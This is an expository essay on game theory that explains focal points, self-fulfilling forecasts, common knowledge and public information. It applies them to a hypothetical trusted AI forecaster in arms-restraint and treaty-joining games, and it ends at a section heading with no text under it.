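# Forecasts from a universally trusted AI as focal points for equilibrium selection

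## Coordination games, focal points and self-fulfilling forecasts

A universally trusted AI forecaster would be a system whose predictions all the parties to a situation, even rivals, read and believe. No such system exists. Some situations have several possible outcomes, each of which would hold if everyone expected it. In those situations, a forecast that everyone believes can decide which outcome happens.

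Two rival governments must each decide whether to expand an arms programme or hold back. Each would hold back if it were sure that the other would, but neither is sure, so they may both expand even though both would rather not. Suppose that both ask the same AI what the other will do, both believe the answer, and each knows that the other believes it. Either forecast would then turn out to be correct, because a forecast of restraint on both sides would give each government the assurance it needs to hold back, while a forecast of an arms race would lead both to expand.

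### The two-state restraint game

The table gives illustrative payoffs for two states that choose at the same time whether to restrain or to race. The first number in each cell is State A's payoff and the second is State B's.

| | State B restrains | State B races |
|---|---|---|
| **State A restrains** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **State A races** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

A state that races against a restrained rival gets 3, but it would get 4 by showing restraint too, so neither state wants to cheat a rival it expects to show restraint. Each fears being the only one to show restraint, which would leave it with 0.

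This is a coordination game because each party's best choice depends on what it expects the other to choose, and the game has more than one equilibrium. An equilibrium is a stable outcome, in which no party gains by changing its own choice alone. Mutual restraint is an equilibrium because a state that switched to racing would lower its payoff from 4 to 3. Mutual racing is also an equilibrium because a state that switched to restraint would lower its payoff from 2 to 0.

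The two lopsided outcomes are not equilibria, which limits what any forecaster could usefully announce. Myerson (2009), in *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict*, points out that the players cannot all believe a prediction that is not an equilibrium, because at least one of them would respond by acting differently. If an AI announced that State A would restrain while State B raced, State A would expect to get 0 from restraining and would race instead.

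Whether a state should restrain depends on the probability *p* it gives to the other side restraining. Restraint yields 4 if the other side also restrains and nothing otherwise, so its expected value is 4*p*. Racing yields 3 if the other side restrains and 2 if it races, so its expected value is 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*. Restraint is therefore better when 4*p* > 2 + *p*, which means *p* > 2/3. A government that sees a 60 per cent chance of its rival holding back should still race, even though it thinks restraint by the rival is more likely than not.

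Payoff dominance and risk dominance favor different equilibria here. Mutual restraint is payoff-dominant because both states are better off in it than in mutual racing. Mutual racing is risk-dominant, meaning that racing is the safer choice when a state has no idea what the other will do. In a symmetric game like this one, the test for risk dominance is to set *p* to one half, which makes restraint worth 2 and racing 2.5. Racing comes out ahead because a state loses 1 by mistakenly racing against a restrained rival, but 2 by mistakenly restraining against a racing one.

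Myerson analyzes a game of the same kind, the stag hunt, in which two people approach each other in a friendly or an aggressive way. Mutual friendliness gives each a payoff of 50, mutual aggression gives each 20, and the threshold is again 2/3. Some economists have proposed that theory should never predict an equilibrium when another one is better for everybody. Myerson rejects this because theorists would then miss real cases in which people are stuck in the worse equilibrium. Two islands could have equally rational inhabitants who play this game every day with the same payoffs, yet people on one island expect friendliness and people on the other expect aggression. Anyone on the second island who acted friendly would cut his own payoff from 20 to 0. The islands differ only in their expectations, and in Myerson's view it takes someone whom the islanders accept as an authority or leader to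 change them.

### Focal points

In *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, Schelling (1980) proposed that when payoffs do not settle which equilibrium to play, people look for a focal point, an outcome that they expect each other to expect because something makes it stand out. His best-known example asks two people to meet in New York City on a given day, with no agreed place or hour and no way to communicate. Any place will do if both choose it. Most of the people he asked chose the information booth at Grand Central Station, and nearly all chose noon.

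Schelling called his sample unscientific and thought people might have given that answer because he had asked them in New Haven, Connecticut. In *Thomas Schelling*, a February 2005 interview by Steelman, he explained that many responses had come from students at New England's single-sex colleges, who met their dates in New York and arrived by train at Grand Central. Students he had asked more recently almost never gave that answer. A focal point therefore depends on who is choosing and when. Schelling thought that finding one could depend on precedent, symmetry or analogy, and more on imagination than on logic. It helps if the candidate is unique. When he gave people a map with one house and many crossroads, the eleven who chose the house all met, while the four who chose crossroads each picked a different one.

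Another of his puzzles is closer to a forecast. He showed people the result of a first ballot, in which Robinson had 29 votes, Jones 28, Smith 19, Brown 15 and White 9, and told them they would each win a reward if they voted for a candidate who got a majority on the second ballot. They had no other reason to care who won. Of 22 people, 20 voted for Robinson. They could coordinate on him because everyone could see his one-vote lead, even though it was no reason to think him the better candidate.

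Focal points also work where interests partly conflict. In one of Schelling's games, two players separately choose heads or tails. If both choose heads, one gets $3 and the other $2. If both choose tails, the amounts are reversed, and if they differ, neither gets anything. If both choose at random, each gets $1.25 on average, so even the player who gets less from a match should want one. Schelling found that people often accepted the less favourable option because they knew the other side would expect them to. He also observed that being able to send messages but not receive them puts a person in a strong position. A parachutist who announces where he is, and adds that his receiver is broken, leaves his partner no choice but to walk to him. A published forecast is similarly one-way, but neither player sends it.

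John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten, two of the founders of modern game theory, tried to find a rule that would pick one equilibrium in every game from the payoffs alone, and they published the result in 1988. Myerson recounts that Schelling had already responded to an early version of the project in 1960, objecting that any theorist could see his own selection rule as self-enforcing once everybody accepted it. This is a strong objection because it means that such a rule, if it worked, would work because people expected each other to follow it, as would a forecaster's predictions.

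### The hundred-state treaty

With two states, a forecast only has to determine whether both restrain or both race. A treaty open to many states shows more clearly how the outcome depends on the number the AI announces.

Suppose 100 states are deciding whether to join a treaty. Twenty will join whatever the others do, and ten will never join. The other 70 will join only if they expect at least 60 members, perhaps because a smaller treaty would burden them without solving the problem. An AI publishes one forecast of how many states will join, and all 100 believe it.

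The reaction function gives the outcome that would follow from announcing each possible forecast. Here, any forecast below 60 produces 20 members, and any forecast of 60 or more produces 90.

| Forecast announced | States that then join | Correct? |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20 | Yes |
| 50 | 20 | No |
| 60 | 90 | No |
| 90 | 90 | Yes |

A forecast of 50 fails because it is too low to bring in the 70 conditional states. A forecast of 60 fails because it brings them all in, which pushes the total above 60. Only forecasts of 20 and 90 come true. Each is a fixed point of the reaction function, a number that the function returns unchanged. A forecast at a fixed point is self-fulfilling, which here means that it is correct once announced.

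Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, studies populations with much the same make-up. Some actors cooperate or defect whatever the others do. Others, whom he calls "trackers", do what they expect most people to do once that expectation passes a personal threshold. In his terms, the 70 conditional states are trackers with the same threshold.

He also stresses that the reaction function depends on how far people believe the forecaster. Suppose that only 35 of the 70 conditional states trust the AI, while the other 35 still expect a treaty of 20 and stay out. A forecast of 90 would then produce 55 members and be wrong. A forecast of 55 would also be wrong, because 55 is below the threshold and the believers would stay out too. The only correct forecast is 20. With 50 believers, a high forecast can come true again, but it has to be 70 rather than 90.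 At least 40 of the conditional states must believe the AI before any forecast other than 20 can come true, and the forecaster has to know how many do.

### Whether a correct public forecast can exist

Economists and sociologists who studied such predictions first argued about whether a public forecast could be correct at all. Oskar Morgenstern, later a founder of game theory, doubted it. According to Perdomo (2025), *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, Morgenstern argued in his 1928 thesis that accurate economic forecasts are generally impossible because a public prediction can negate itself. One of his examples was Sherlock Holmes fleeing Professor Moriarty by train. If Holmes expects Moriarty to wait for him at Dover, he gets off at an earlier station, but if he expects Moriarty to foresee that, he stays on to Dover, and so on without end.

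The same difficulty arises in the treaty example if the 70 conditional states are instead free riders, who join only if they expect fewer than 60 members. Any forecast below 60 then produces 90 members, and any forecast of 60 or more produces 20, so whatever number is forecast turns out to be wrong. Palacio-Vera calls such actors "hermits" because they do the opposite of what they expect everybody else to do.

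The sociologist Robert Merton described the reverse case in 1948, when he coined the term "self-fulfilling prophecy" for a belief that is false when people first hold it but becomes true because it changes their behaviour. *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies* (2009), a chapter in the *Oxford Handbook of Analytical Sociology*, notes that he illustrated it with an invented bank run. Depositors hear a rumour that a sound bank is in trouble and withdraw their money, which causes the bank to fail. A forecast of 90 treaty members could likewise start out at odds with what the 70 conditional states had expected before they read it.

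Two papers from 1954 answered Morgenstern. In *The Predictability of Social Events*, Grunberg and Modigliani considered a commodity market in which suppliers adjust their plans to the price a forecaster announces. Herbert Simon considered elections in which voters react to published polls. Both papers used Brouwer's fixed-point theorem to show that a correct public prediction exists if the reaction function is continuous and bounded.

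For a single quantity, showing that a correct forecast exists needs no advanced mathematics. Let the forecast and the outcome both lie between 0 and 100. The outcome minus the forecast is zero or more when the forecaster announces 0, and zero or less when the forecaster announces 100. If this difference changes without jumps as the forecast rises, it must equal zero for at least one forecast, which is therefore correct.

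The treaty does not meet the condition, because its reaction function jumps at 60 and states come in whole numbers. *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory* (Heitzig, 2026) builds on a theorem that Alfred Tarski published in 1955, which replaces continuity with the requirement that the function never falls as its input rises. The original treaty meets this requirement, because its jump is upwards and a higher forecast never deters any state from joining, so a fixed point must exist. In the free-rider version, a higher forecast does deter states. The outcome exceeds the forecast by 31 when the AI announces 59 and falls short of it by 40 when the AI announces 60, and there is no whole number between 59 and 60 at which the two could match.

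The 1954 result has other limits. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, extended the question to a whole economy under uncertainty and found that a statistically correct public prediction may not exist unless the forecaster bases it on a very narrow class of data. A correct forecast may also exist but be hard to find. Palacio-Vera remarks that a forecaster would need to know every equation of the model, including the one for its own credibility, and might never find the right number. Perdomo is more hopeful, proving that learning algorithms can efficiently find predictions that match outcomes on average, even where the reaction function jumps, provided that outcomes stay within a bounded range and the forecaster may randomise. But he also shows that predictions can pass every such test and still lead to a poor equilibrium.

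Grunberg and Modigliani concluded that the main difficulties of predicting social events are those of private prediction, in which the people concerned never see the forecast. That conclusion doesn't fit the treaty, where making the forecast public can remove the main difficulty. To forecast privately, an analyst would have to guess what the 70 conditional states already expected of one another, which may be unknowable. But if all those states believed the analyst, a public forecast of 90 would be right. Palacio-Vera reaches the same result for populations of trackers. If people fully believe the forecaster, a correct public prediction is possible even where a correct private one is not.

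More than one forecast can be self-consistent, however. Heitzig writes that the trouble with such forecasts is "not existence but multiplicity". He imagines a founder who asks an AI how likely her company is to succeed, knowing that her investors will also read the answer. Announcing either 0.1 or 0.9 makes the announced probability correct. Announcing 0.8 does too, though only precariously. The restraint game has the same structure. If the AI announces the probability that each state will restrain, 0 and 1 both come true. So can 2/3, at which a state is indifferent between restraining and racing, but only if each state then happens to restrain with exactly that probability.

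Neither the proofs of 1954 nor accuracy provides a way to choose among such numbers. An AI that forecast 20 treaty members and an AI that forecast 90 would both have perfect records, but the treaty would have 70 more members in the second case.

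## How a forecast becomes common knowledge

A self-fulfilling forecast comes true only if the parties act on it. Suppose the AI forecasts that both states in the restraint game will hold back. State A reads the forecast and thinks highly of the AI, but it knows that State B will hold back only if State B has also read the forecast and believes it. If State B never saw it, State B will probably race, and State A would get 0 for restraining. State A therefore has little reason to believe the forecast until it has grounds to think State B believes it too.

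### From reading a forecast to common knowledge

Suppose State A then learns from a reliable spy that State B has read the forecast and trusts the AI. State B may still not know that State A has read it, and may therefore race to protect itself. State A can foresee this, so it should race as well. A second spy, working for State B, could report that State A has read the forecast, but State A would then have to ask whether State B knows about the first spy. However many reports arrive, a similar question remains. No such question remains only when the forecast is common knowledge, which means that each government knows that the other has read and believes it, knows that the other knows this, and so on without end.

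No government could check an endless list of statements one by one. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge*, the philosopher David Lewis gave the first full philosophical analysis of common knowledge in *Convention* (1969), and the game theorist Robert Aumann independently defined it in 1976. Lewis and Aumann both show how a single event can establish every statement on the list.

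For Lewis, common knowledge begins with a state of affairs that gives everyone reason to believe some fact and to believe that the others have the same reason. If two delegations in the same room watch the AI's forecast appear on a screen, each can see the other looking at it. Anyone who assumes the others can reason in ordinary ways can then work out as many levels of "they know that we know" as the situation requires. Bozdag and Roy (2025), in *Common Knowledge, Sailboats, and Publicity*, read Lewis as explaining what makes an event public. They argue that a fact can be public in his sense even when the endless list of such "they know" statements is not strictly true.

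*Approximate common knowledge revisited* (Morris, 1999) presents a version of Aumann's mathematical definition. Each party's information divides the possible states of the world into groups, and the party knows only which group contains the true one. A fact is common knowledge if an event has occurred that guarantees the fact and that cannot occur without both parties knowing it has. The joint session qualifies, because neither delegation could attend it without knowing that it took place. A forecast that State A receives over an encrypted link does not qualify, because State B cannot tell whether State A received it.

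The political scientist Michael Chwe used this idea to explain why societies spend so much on ceremonies. *Culture, Circles, and Commercials* (Chwe 1998) argues that a ritual's publicity matters as well as its content. The same logic, it argues, explains why people who need to coordinate sit in circles facing inward, and why sellers of "social" goods advertise on popular and expensive television shows. Chwe developed the argument in a book, *Rational Ritual* (2001). An article about the book, *From Weddings to Football, the Value of Communal Activities*, uses the example of a presidential inauguration. Its words matter less than everybody watching knowing that everybody else is watching, since people are more willing to support an authority when they expect others to support it. An AI's forecast would need the same kind of audience to become common knowledge. If each government received the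 forecast in a secret briefing, even with identical wording, it would not know that the others had received it too.

### The electronic mail game

Governments can confirm to each other that they received the forecast, but these confirmations can fail to replace a public event however many get through, as Rubinstein (1989) showed in *The Electronic Mail Game*. The example below uses his argument with the payoffs of the restraint game and the starting probabilities from a worked version of the proof in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

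With probability 0.51, racing is the best choice for each state whatever the other does. Otherwise, the states are in the restraint game. Only State A learns which is the case. If it is the restraint game, State A's computer automatically sends a message to State B's computer, which automatically confirms receipt. State A's computer then confirms the confirmation, and so on. Each message has a 1 per cent chance of being lost, so the exchange eventually stops. Each government then sees how many messages its own computer sent and chooses whether to race.

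Suppose first that State B has received no message. Either racing is best (probability 0.51) or the first message was lost (probability 0.49 × 0.01 = 0.0049). State B is therefore about 99 per cent sure that racing is best, so it races.

Now suppose that State A has sent one message and heard nothing back. Either its message was lost, which has a probability of 0.01, or the message arrived and the confirmation was lost, which has a probability of 0.99 × 0.01, or 0.0099. Given that one of these happened, the probability that the message was lost is 50.25 per cent, and in that case State B has received nothing and races. Even if State B would restrain in the other case, the probability of restraint is only 49.75 per cent, well below the two-thirds State A needs, so State A races.

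State B faces the same problem if it has received one message, confirmed it and heard nothing more. Its confirmation is slightly more likely to have been lost than State A's next message, and if the confirmation was lost, State A races for the reason just given. So State B races too. The same argument applies at every later step. After twenty messages, both governments know that they are in the restraint game, know that the other knows it, and so on for several more levels, but each still races because it can't be sure its last message arrived.

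Few people would expect real officials to reason this way, and Rubinstein himself called the example paradoxical. The result also depends on the payoffs. If a state needed only a 40 per cent chance of restraint by the other side, rather than two-thirds, State A could choose restraint after a single unanswered message, and the argument would fail at its second step. The problem arises when racing is the risk-dominant choice, as it is here.

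Players can coordinate more easily when a neutral sender informs them both than when they exchange confirmations. *Coordination in an email game without "almost common knowledge"* (2003) changes Rubinstein's story by adding a mediator who informs both players in the same way. The players can then coordinate on the riskier and more rewarding outcome if messages fail rarely enough, with the threshold depending on the payoffs. In the restraint game, suppose an AI sends its forecast to each state separately, with a 1 per cent chance of failure for each message and no confirmations. A state that receives the forecast is 99 per cent sure that the other has it too. If the other state restrains whenever it receives the forecast, this is ample reason to restrain, and any failure rate below one-third would still give enough reason. The two governments then coordinate, despite having fewer levels of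 knowledge than they had after twenty confirmations.

With more than two parties, it matters whether they all hear the forecast together. Morris (2000), in *Faulty Communication*, found that Rubinstein's result still holds when several players meet publicly but never all at once. A forecast delivered to the hundred treaty states in a series of regional briefings could therefore fail where a single announcement to all of them would succeed.

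### Common p-belief

The mediator example works because coordination does not need certainty. *Approximating common knowledge with common beliefs* (Monderer and Samet, 1989) replaces "knows" in the definition of common knowledge with "believes with probability at least *p*". A fact is common *p*-belief if both parties give it a probability of at least *p*, both give at least *p* to the claim that both do so, and so on. As with common knowledge, a single event can establish every level of belief, but it must be one that both parties believe with probability at least *p* whenever it happens.

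If each government in the restraint game restrains when it believes the forecast and races when it doesn't, State A's confidence that State B believes the forecast is also its estimate of the chance that State B will restrain.

| Confidence that the other state believes the forecast | Value of restraining | Value of racing |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2.4 | 2.6 |
| 80% | 3.2 | 2.8 |
| 100% | 4.0 | 3.0 |

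A believer should restrain if it gives the other state an 80 per cent chance of believing the forecast, and race if it gives only 60 per cent. But State A's confidence is not enough. If State B believes the forecast but gives State A only a 60 per cent chance of believing it, State B will race, and the assumption that believers restrain no longer holds. Both states' confidence must be above two-thirds, and each must be confident enough that the other's is. Common *p*-belief expresses this requirement. It also explains why coordination fails in the mail game, since exchanging confirmations never makes the restraint game common *p*-belief for any *p* of one half or more.

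Even with shared confidence of 80 per cent, a believer restrains alone one time in five and gets 0. It accepts this risk because restraint has a higher average payoff. A government that could not survive a single such mistake would have different payoffs and would need more confidence to restrain.

It is also easy to overestimate how much confidence the parties share. A government could be 80 per cent sure that its rival has read the forecast, and 80 per cent sure that its rival knows the government has read it too, yet be only 60 per cent sure that both are true. If the rival will show restraint only when both are true, the government can be at most 60 per cent sure of that restraint, which is not enough. Morris's 1999 paper gives a general version of this problem, constructing cases in which each player is almost always highly confident of each statement in the chain "I believe that you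 believe that I believe", taken separately, but the players never have common *p*-belief for any *p* above one half.

The hundred-state treaty can succeed despite more doubt, and no single state's doubts matter much, because 40 believers among its 70 conditional states are enough. A conditional state that believes a high forecast therefore needs only 39 of the other 69 to believe it too. If it gives each of them a 57 per cent chance of believing, it expects just over 60 members and joins.

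Shared confidence also limits open disagreement. Aumann showed in 1976 that two people who start from the same assumptions cannot hold different probability estimates if those estimates are common knowledge. Monderer and Samet extended this result to common *p*-belief, and Neeman (1993) lowered their limit on the difference between estimates to 1 − *p* in *A Note on Approximating Agreeing to Disagree Results with Common p-Beliefs*. If *p* is 80 per cent, two governments' estimates of the chance of success can differ by at most 20 percentage points. The limit may not apply to rival governments, because they may start from different assumptions.

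### How much weight a public forecast gets

A public forecast also affects how governments use the information they already have. In *Social Value of Public Information*, Morris and Shin (2002) studied a large group of people who each want to choose an action that fits the facts and is close to what the others choose. Each person sees a public signal, which everyone shares, and a private one. A signal's precision is 1 divided by the variance of its random error, so a more precise signal tends to have smaller errors.

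In equilibrium, the weight that each person puts on the public signal is

*a* / (*a* + *b*(1 − *r*)),

where *a* is the precision of the public signal, *b* is the precision of the private signal, and *r*, between 0 and 1, is how much the person cares about matching others. Somebody who did not care about matching would have *r* = 0 and would weight the two signals by their precision alone. With *a* = *b* = 1, that person would put a weight of 0.5 on each. With *r* = 0.75, the weight on the public signal rises to 0.8.

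Suppose that many states must each decide how much to spend on monitoring a new weapon. The AI's public estimate of the right amount is 60, and one state's own analysts put it at 40, with equal precision. If the state cared only about spending the right amount, it would spend 50. With *r* = 0.75 it spends 56. The extra weight on the AI's estimate is rational. The state knows that the others have all read that estimate and that none of them has read its analysts' report, so the AI's estimate is the better guide to what they will spend. The analysts' figure gets less weight at each further level of guessing. Its weight is one half in the state's best estimate of the right amount, one quarter in its estimate of what others believe, and one eighth in its estimate of what others think others believe.

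The drawback is that an error in the public signal affects everyone's decision and does not average out. Morris and Shin found that making the public signal more precise can even leave people worse off, because they rely on it more before it is accurate enough to justify doing so. Many readers took this as an argument against openness by central banks. Svensson (2006) showed that more precision does harm only if *a*/*b* is less than (2*r* − 1)(1 − *r*), which is at most 1/8, when *r* is 0.75. The variance of the error in the public signal would therefore have to be more than eight times that in each person's private signal. The table shows the result for *b* = 1 and *r* = 0.75, the value of *r* most favourable to Morris and Shin's concern.

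| Precision of the public signal | Weight people put on it | Average squared error of their actions |
|---|---|---|
| No public signal | 0 | 1.00 |
| 1/8 | 0.33 | 1.33 |
| 1/2 | 0.67 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.68 |
| 4 | 0.94 | 0.22 |

A public signal as accurate as the private ones therefore helps, even though people rely on it too much. Svensson thought it extremely unlikely that a central bank, with its large staff and data, would be eight times noisier than an individual. A forecaster that rival governments had any reason to trust should also be less noisy than that.

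Morris, Shin and Tong, in their response to Svensson, accepted his conclusions but added two qualifications. When people's wish to match each other is very strong, the public signal must be nearly as precise as the private ones to be better than no public signal. At *r* = 0.95, it needs 90 per cent of their precision. The public signal can also do harm if it shares an error with the private signals. In one of their cases, a central bank made a more precise announcement when it used all its sources than when it ignored one that shared an error with private opinion, but the average squared error of people's actions rose from 0.35 to 0.39. If an AI learned from the same reports and news as the governments' own analysts, its agreement with them would look like independent confirmation even though it came partly from a shared error. They also warned that a central bank that shapes market beliefs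 will see "merely its own reflection" when it looks to the market for information. An AI that updated its forecast from governments' reactions to the previous one would have the same problem.

James and Lawler (2007) found in *Optimal Policy Intervention and the Social Value of Public Information* that the case against public disclosure is considerably stronger when the central bank also intervenes directly in the economy. An institution that published forecasts and also acted on the outcome, for example by paying states to join a treaty, would be in a similar position.

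These results concern how well actions fit the facts. In Morris and Shin's model, one person's gain from matching others is another's loss, so matching adds nothing to total welfare. Their model also has only one equilibrium. In the restraint game, both states gain from matching on restraint, and relying heavily on the forecast allows them to do so. The danger of overweighting applies more to forecasts that also include claims about the world, such as how powerful a new weapon is.

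### Private copies and one published answer

If each government ran its own copy of an AI forecaster, each could learn the forecast without knowing that the others had. The philosopher Bart Geurts (2024) gives a simple example of this problem. Betty e-mails Fred that she will be in town tomorrow, then sends Barney the same message separately. Both men now know, but neither knows that the other does. If she had written to both in one message, each would also have known that the other knew.

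Private copies are worse than Betty's two e-mails because their answers may differ. One government may ask whether its rival will "hold back" and the other whether its rival will "expand". Language models' output is usually partly random, so even identical questions can produce different answers. One government may also use an older version of the model or add secret intelligence to its question. Neither government can see the other's answer. Suppose that wording, randomness, model version and added intelligence each have an independent 10 per cent chance of making State B's answer differ from State A's. The chance that none of them does is 0.9 to the fourth power, or about 66 per cent, just below the two-thirds that State A needs. Restraint would be worth 2.62 to State A, and racing 2.66.

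State A could show State B a transcript, but State B wouldn't know whether State A had asked twenty times and shown only the answer that suited it.

Secret information can undermine shared confidence even when it makes each side better informed. In an example from Morris's 1999 paper, two people with no private information are both almost certain of a fact, and the fact is common *p*-belief for a high *p*. Each then receives accurate but slightly different private information. In most cases both remain certain of the fact, but it is no longer common *p*-belief for any *p* of one half or more. This is because in one unlikely case the second person doubts the fact, in a neighbouring case the first person thinks the second probably doubts it, and so on, as in the mail game. Governments that each adjusted a published forecast using their own secrets could lose their shared confidence in the same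 way.

Rivals may gain more from a shared source than allies do. *Forecasting and Manipulating the Forecasts of Others* (Babichenko, 2026) models two players who try to move the same quantity, which each sees only through a private, noisy signal. Both did better when they shared one pooled signal, and the gain was about ten times larger when they wanted to move the quantity in opposite directions than when they had the same target. With private signals, rivals waste effort trying to influence what the other infers. The model is highly simplified, and its shared signal pools everything the players observe, which governments would be reluctant to do.

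A forecast that is to serve as common knowledge therefore needs four things:

- One published answer. All parties should see the same text from the same source, as traders do with the prediction market prices that Nechepurenko (2026) describes in *Price as Focal Point*. Governments can still consult private copies, but the published answer is the one that each can expect the others to use.
- A fixed question. The parties should agree the wording, the model version and the permitted inputs before anyone sees an answer, and should define what would count as restraint. Otherwise two governments could read the same forecast as a prediction of different things.
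- A known time. If the forecast appears at an agreed hour, before the governments have to decide, none of them has to wonder whether the others have read it yet or are waiting for a later version.
- Visible reliance on it. Publication shows that the others have had the chance to read the forecast, but not that they believe it, which depends on their reasons for trusting the forecaster.

Visible reliance is the hardest of these to arrange. *Common Knowledge on Networks* (2015) suggests that a group can build common knowledge by having its members publicly declare their willingness face to face. But in the restraint game, even a state that plans to race does better if its rival restrains, so it too would like its rival to believe that it accepts the forecast. It could declare this publicly without giving anything up. Stopping a production line where inspectors can see it would be more convincing,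 because a state that meant to race would lose time by doing so.

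## How a forecast selects one equilibrium

Once every state has read the forecast and trusts the others to rely on it, each can use the published number as its estimate of how many states will join. It then only has to compare that number with the number it needs.

### From the announcement to the outcome

In the hundred-state treaty, only forecasts of 20 and 90 come true. If the AI announces 90, each of the 70 conditional states joins because 90 is above its threshold of 60. No state then wants to change its decision, since every conditional state is in a treaty large enough to be worth its burdens.

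If the AI announces 20 instead, each conditional state stays out. No state wants to change its decision here either, because a conditional state that joined alone would be the twenty-first member of a treaty that needs 60.

In both cases, the states want the same things and know the same facts about the treaty. Only their expectations of one another differ, and they take those from the forecast. Without it, a conditional state would have to guess what the other 69 expected, knowing that each of them was trying to guess what it expected.

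Taken by themselves, the 70 conditional states are playing a many-player stag hunt. *Equilibrium Selection in Stag Hunt Games* (Carlsson and van Damme, 1991) defines this as a game where each player chooses between a safe action with a certain payoff and a risky action that pays more as more players choose it. The game has two strict equilibria, one where everyone plays safe and one where everyone takes the risk. "Strict" means that anyone who switched alone would be worse off, so a state that believes the forecast has a positive reason to do what the AI predicts.

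A forecast of 50 leads to only 20 members. Suppose the AI then announces the latest result as its next forecast and the states decide again. It announces 20, 20 states join, and the forecast is correct. Starting from 59 would also lead to 20, but starting from 60 would bring in 90 states, and the AI would announce 90 from then on. Smaller corrections would lead to the same final results. For example, an AI that started at 50 and moved halfway towards each result would still approach 20, announcing 35, then 27.5, and so on.

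An AI that repeatedly revises its forecast therefore finds an equilibrium, but which one depends on its first forecast. An AI that first forecast 50 and learned only from its mistakes would settle on 20 without observing that a forecast of 60 or more brings in 90 states.

### Facts about the world and forecasts of behaviour

In a forecast, an AI can give governments facts, such as how dangerous an arms race would be, or predict what the other side will do. New facts can change which equilibria exist, but only a prediction of what others will do selects one of them.

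In the restraint game, let *d* be the harm that a new weapon does to the state that builds it, for instance through accidents. Racing then yields 3 − *d* against a restrained rival and 2 − *d* against a racing one. If *p* is again the chance that the rival restrains, restraint is better when 4*p* > 2 + *p* − *d*, or *p* > (2 − *d*)/3.

| Harm to the builder (*d*) | Racing against restraint | Racing against racing | Chance of restraint needed | Equilibria |
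|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 2 | More than 2/3 | Mutual restraint, mutual racing |
| 1 | 2 | 1 | More than 1/3 | Mutual restraint, mutual racing |
| 3 | 0 | −1 | None | Mutual restraint only |

If an AI convinced both governments that *d* was 3, each would restrain even if it were certain that the other would race, so the AI would end the race without predicting what either would do. If *d* were 1, a prediction would still matter, but the governments would need less confidence in it. But if the weapon benefited its owner enough to make *d* lower than −1, mutual racing would be the only equilibrium.

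The same thing can happen in the treaty. If the AI reported that 20 members were enough to solve the problem, and the conditional states lowered their threshold to 20, a forecast of 20 members would no longer be correct, because it would lead all 70 conditional states to join.

Real predictions often mix the two kinds of information. Nechepurenko observes that a prediction market price indicates both what may happen and what people with money at stake seem to think will happen. Similarly, a government that changed course after reading a forecast of mutual restraint might have inferred that the AI knew something new about the weapon.

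A public event can select an equilibrium without conveying any facts. Economists call an event a "sunspot" if people coordinate on it even though it has no bearing on their payoffs. For example, a coin tossed in front of both governments could decide between restraint and racing if each expected the other to follow it. The AI's record of accuracy helps with selection because it gives each government a reason to expect the other to follow the AI's forecast rather than the coin.

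### Predictive assistants for shared facilities

The closest existing theory of such a forecaster comes from *Coordinating users of shared facilities via data-driven predictive assistants and game theory* (Geiger, Besserve and colleagues, 2018). It models people who each choose a time slot at a shared facility, such as a cafeteria or a road, and would rather avoid crowds. An automated assistant publishes a forecast of how busy each slot will be. Everyone trusts the forecast and uses it to pick the slot that best suits their own preferences. The assistant has no access to those preferences and cannot assign slots or pay anyone to move.

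The assistant's policy is the rule it uses to turn public data into a forecast. The policy is a self-fulfilling prophecy if the probabilities the assistant announces always match the probabilities with which the outcomes then occur. In the terms used for the treaty, each forecast is then a fixed point of the reaction function.

Geiger and colleagues compare the users' choices with the equilibria of a game without the assistant, where users can work out for themselves what to expect of one another. Because the users have private information, these are Bayesian Nash equilibria, in which each user has a rule for what to do given what it knows, and none can expect to gain by changing its rule alone. Their first theorem is that if the assistant's policy is a self-fulfilling prophecy, the users' choices form a Bayesian Nash equilibrium. Each user does what is best given the forecast, and the forecast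 correctly describes what the others do, so each user does what is best given what the others do.

The theorem's converse holds for strict equilibria, so every strict Bayesian Nash equilibrium has a self-fulfilling policy that produces it. Strictness matters because a user who is indifferent between two slots may not choose the one that the forecast requires. Announcing a 2/3 chance of restraint in the restraint game has this weakness, because it would leave each state indifferent. Mutual restraint and mutual racing are both strict, so the AI can bring about either one by announcing it.

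The theorem requires that users' private information not help them predict the outcome once they have the public data. Commuters can meet this condition more easily than governments. For example, a state with a spy in its rival's defence ministry may have good reason to depart from a forecast that is accurate given the public data.

The second theorem covers very large populations, where the assistant can observe only totals, such as the share of people in each slot. It shows that a self-fulfilling policy exists if people's preferences vary enough. If everyone were identical, a forecast that noon would be quiet would send them all there at noon and so be wrong. Together, the theorems show that a forecaster can select an equilibrium by predicting aggregate behaviour, without predicting what each person will do. An AI could therefore forecast how many members a treaty will have without naming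 the states it expects to join, which governments might find easier to accept.

When people with identical preferences all choose the same cafeteria slot, they get in each other's way. Identical preferences don't cause this problem in the treaty, because the treaty becomes more worthwhile as more states join.

Re-forecasting can also cycle forever in a crowded facility, which it does not do in the treaty. In one example, two users choose between two slots and each wants to avoid the other. The assistant first predicts that both will choose slot 0, so both choose slot 1. It then predicts that both will choose slot 1, so both choose slot 0, and the cycle repeats. A conventional statistical forecaster fitted to this record would give equal odds to both users choosing slot 0 and both choosing slot 1. It would miss the two equilibria, in which the users choose different slots.

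Geiger and colleagues propose an algorithm that adjusts each forecast by a fixed fraction of the last error. Suppose the share of people who choose noon is 0.9 minus 0.8 times the share that the assistant predicts. A forecast of 0.9 then produces a share of 0.18. If the assistant announced 0.18 the next day, the share would rise to 0.756, and the forecasts would keep overshooting for many days. If it instead corrected 1/1.8 of the error, or about 56 per cent, it would announce 0.5, and the share would also be 0.5. The correct fraction is hard to know because it depends on how strongly people respond to the forecast.

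Geiger and colleagues tested the algorithm in a campus cafeteria with about 400 customers a day. They forecast the queue with the algorithm for 35 days and with a simple average of past days for another 35. The algorithm's average squared error was 69.56, about 6 per cent lower than the simple average's 74.25. Only 15 to 45 people used the app each day, so this is weak evidence that the forecasts shaped the queue. The trial also measured accuracy rather than whether people waited less, and Geiger and colleagues acknowledge that an equilibrium can be quite inefficient.

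### How a good forecaster can create the choice it resolves

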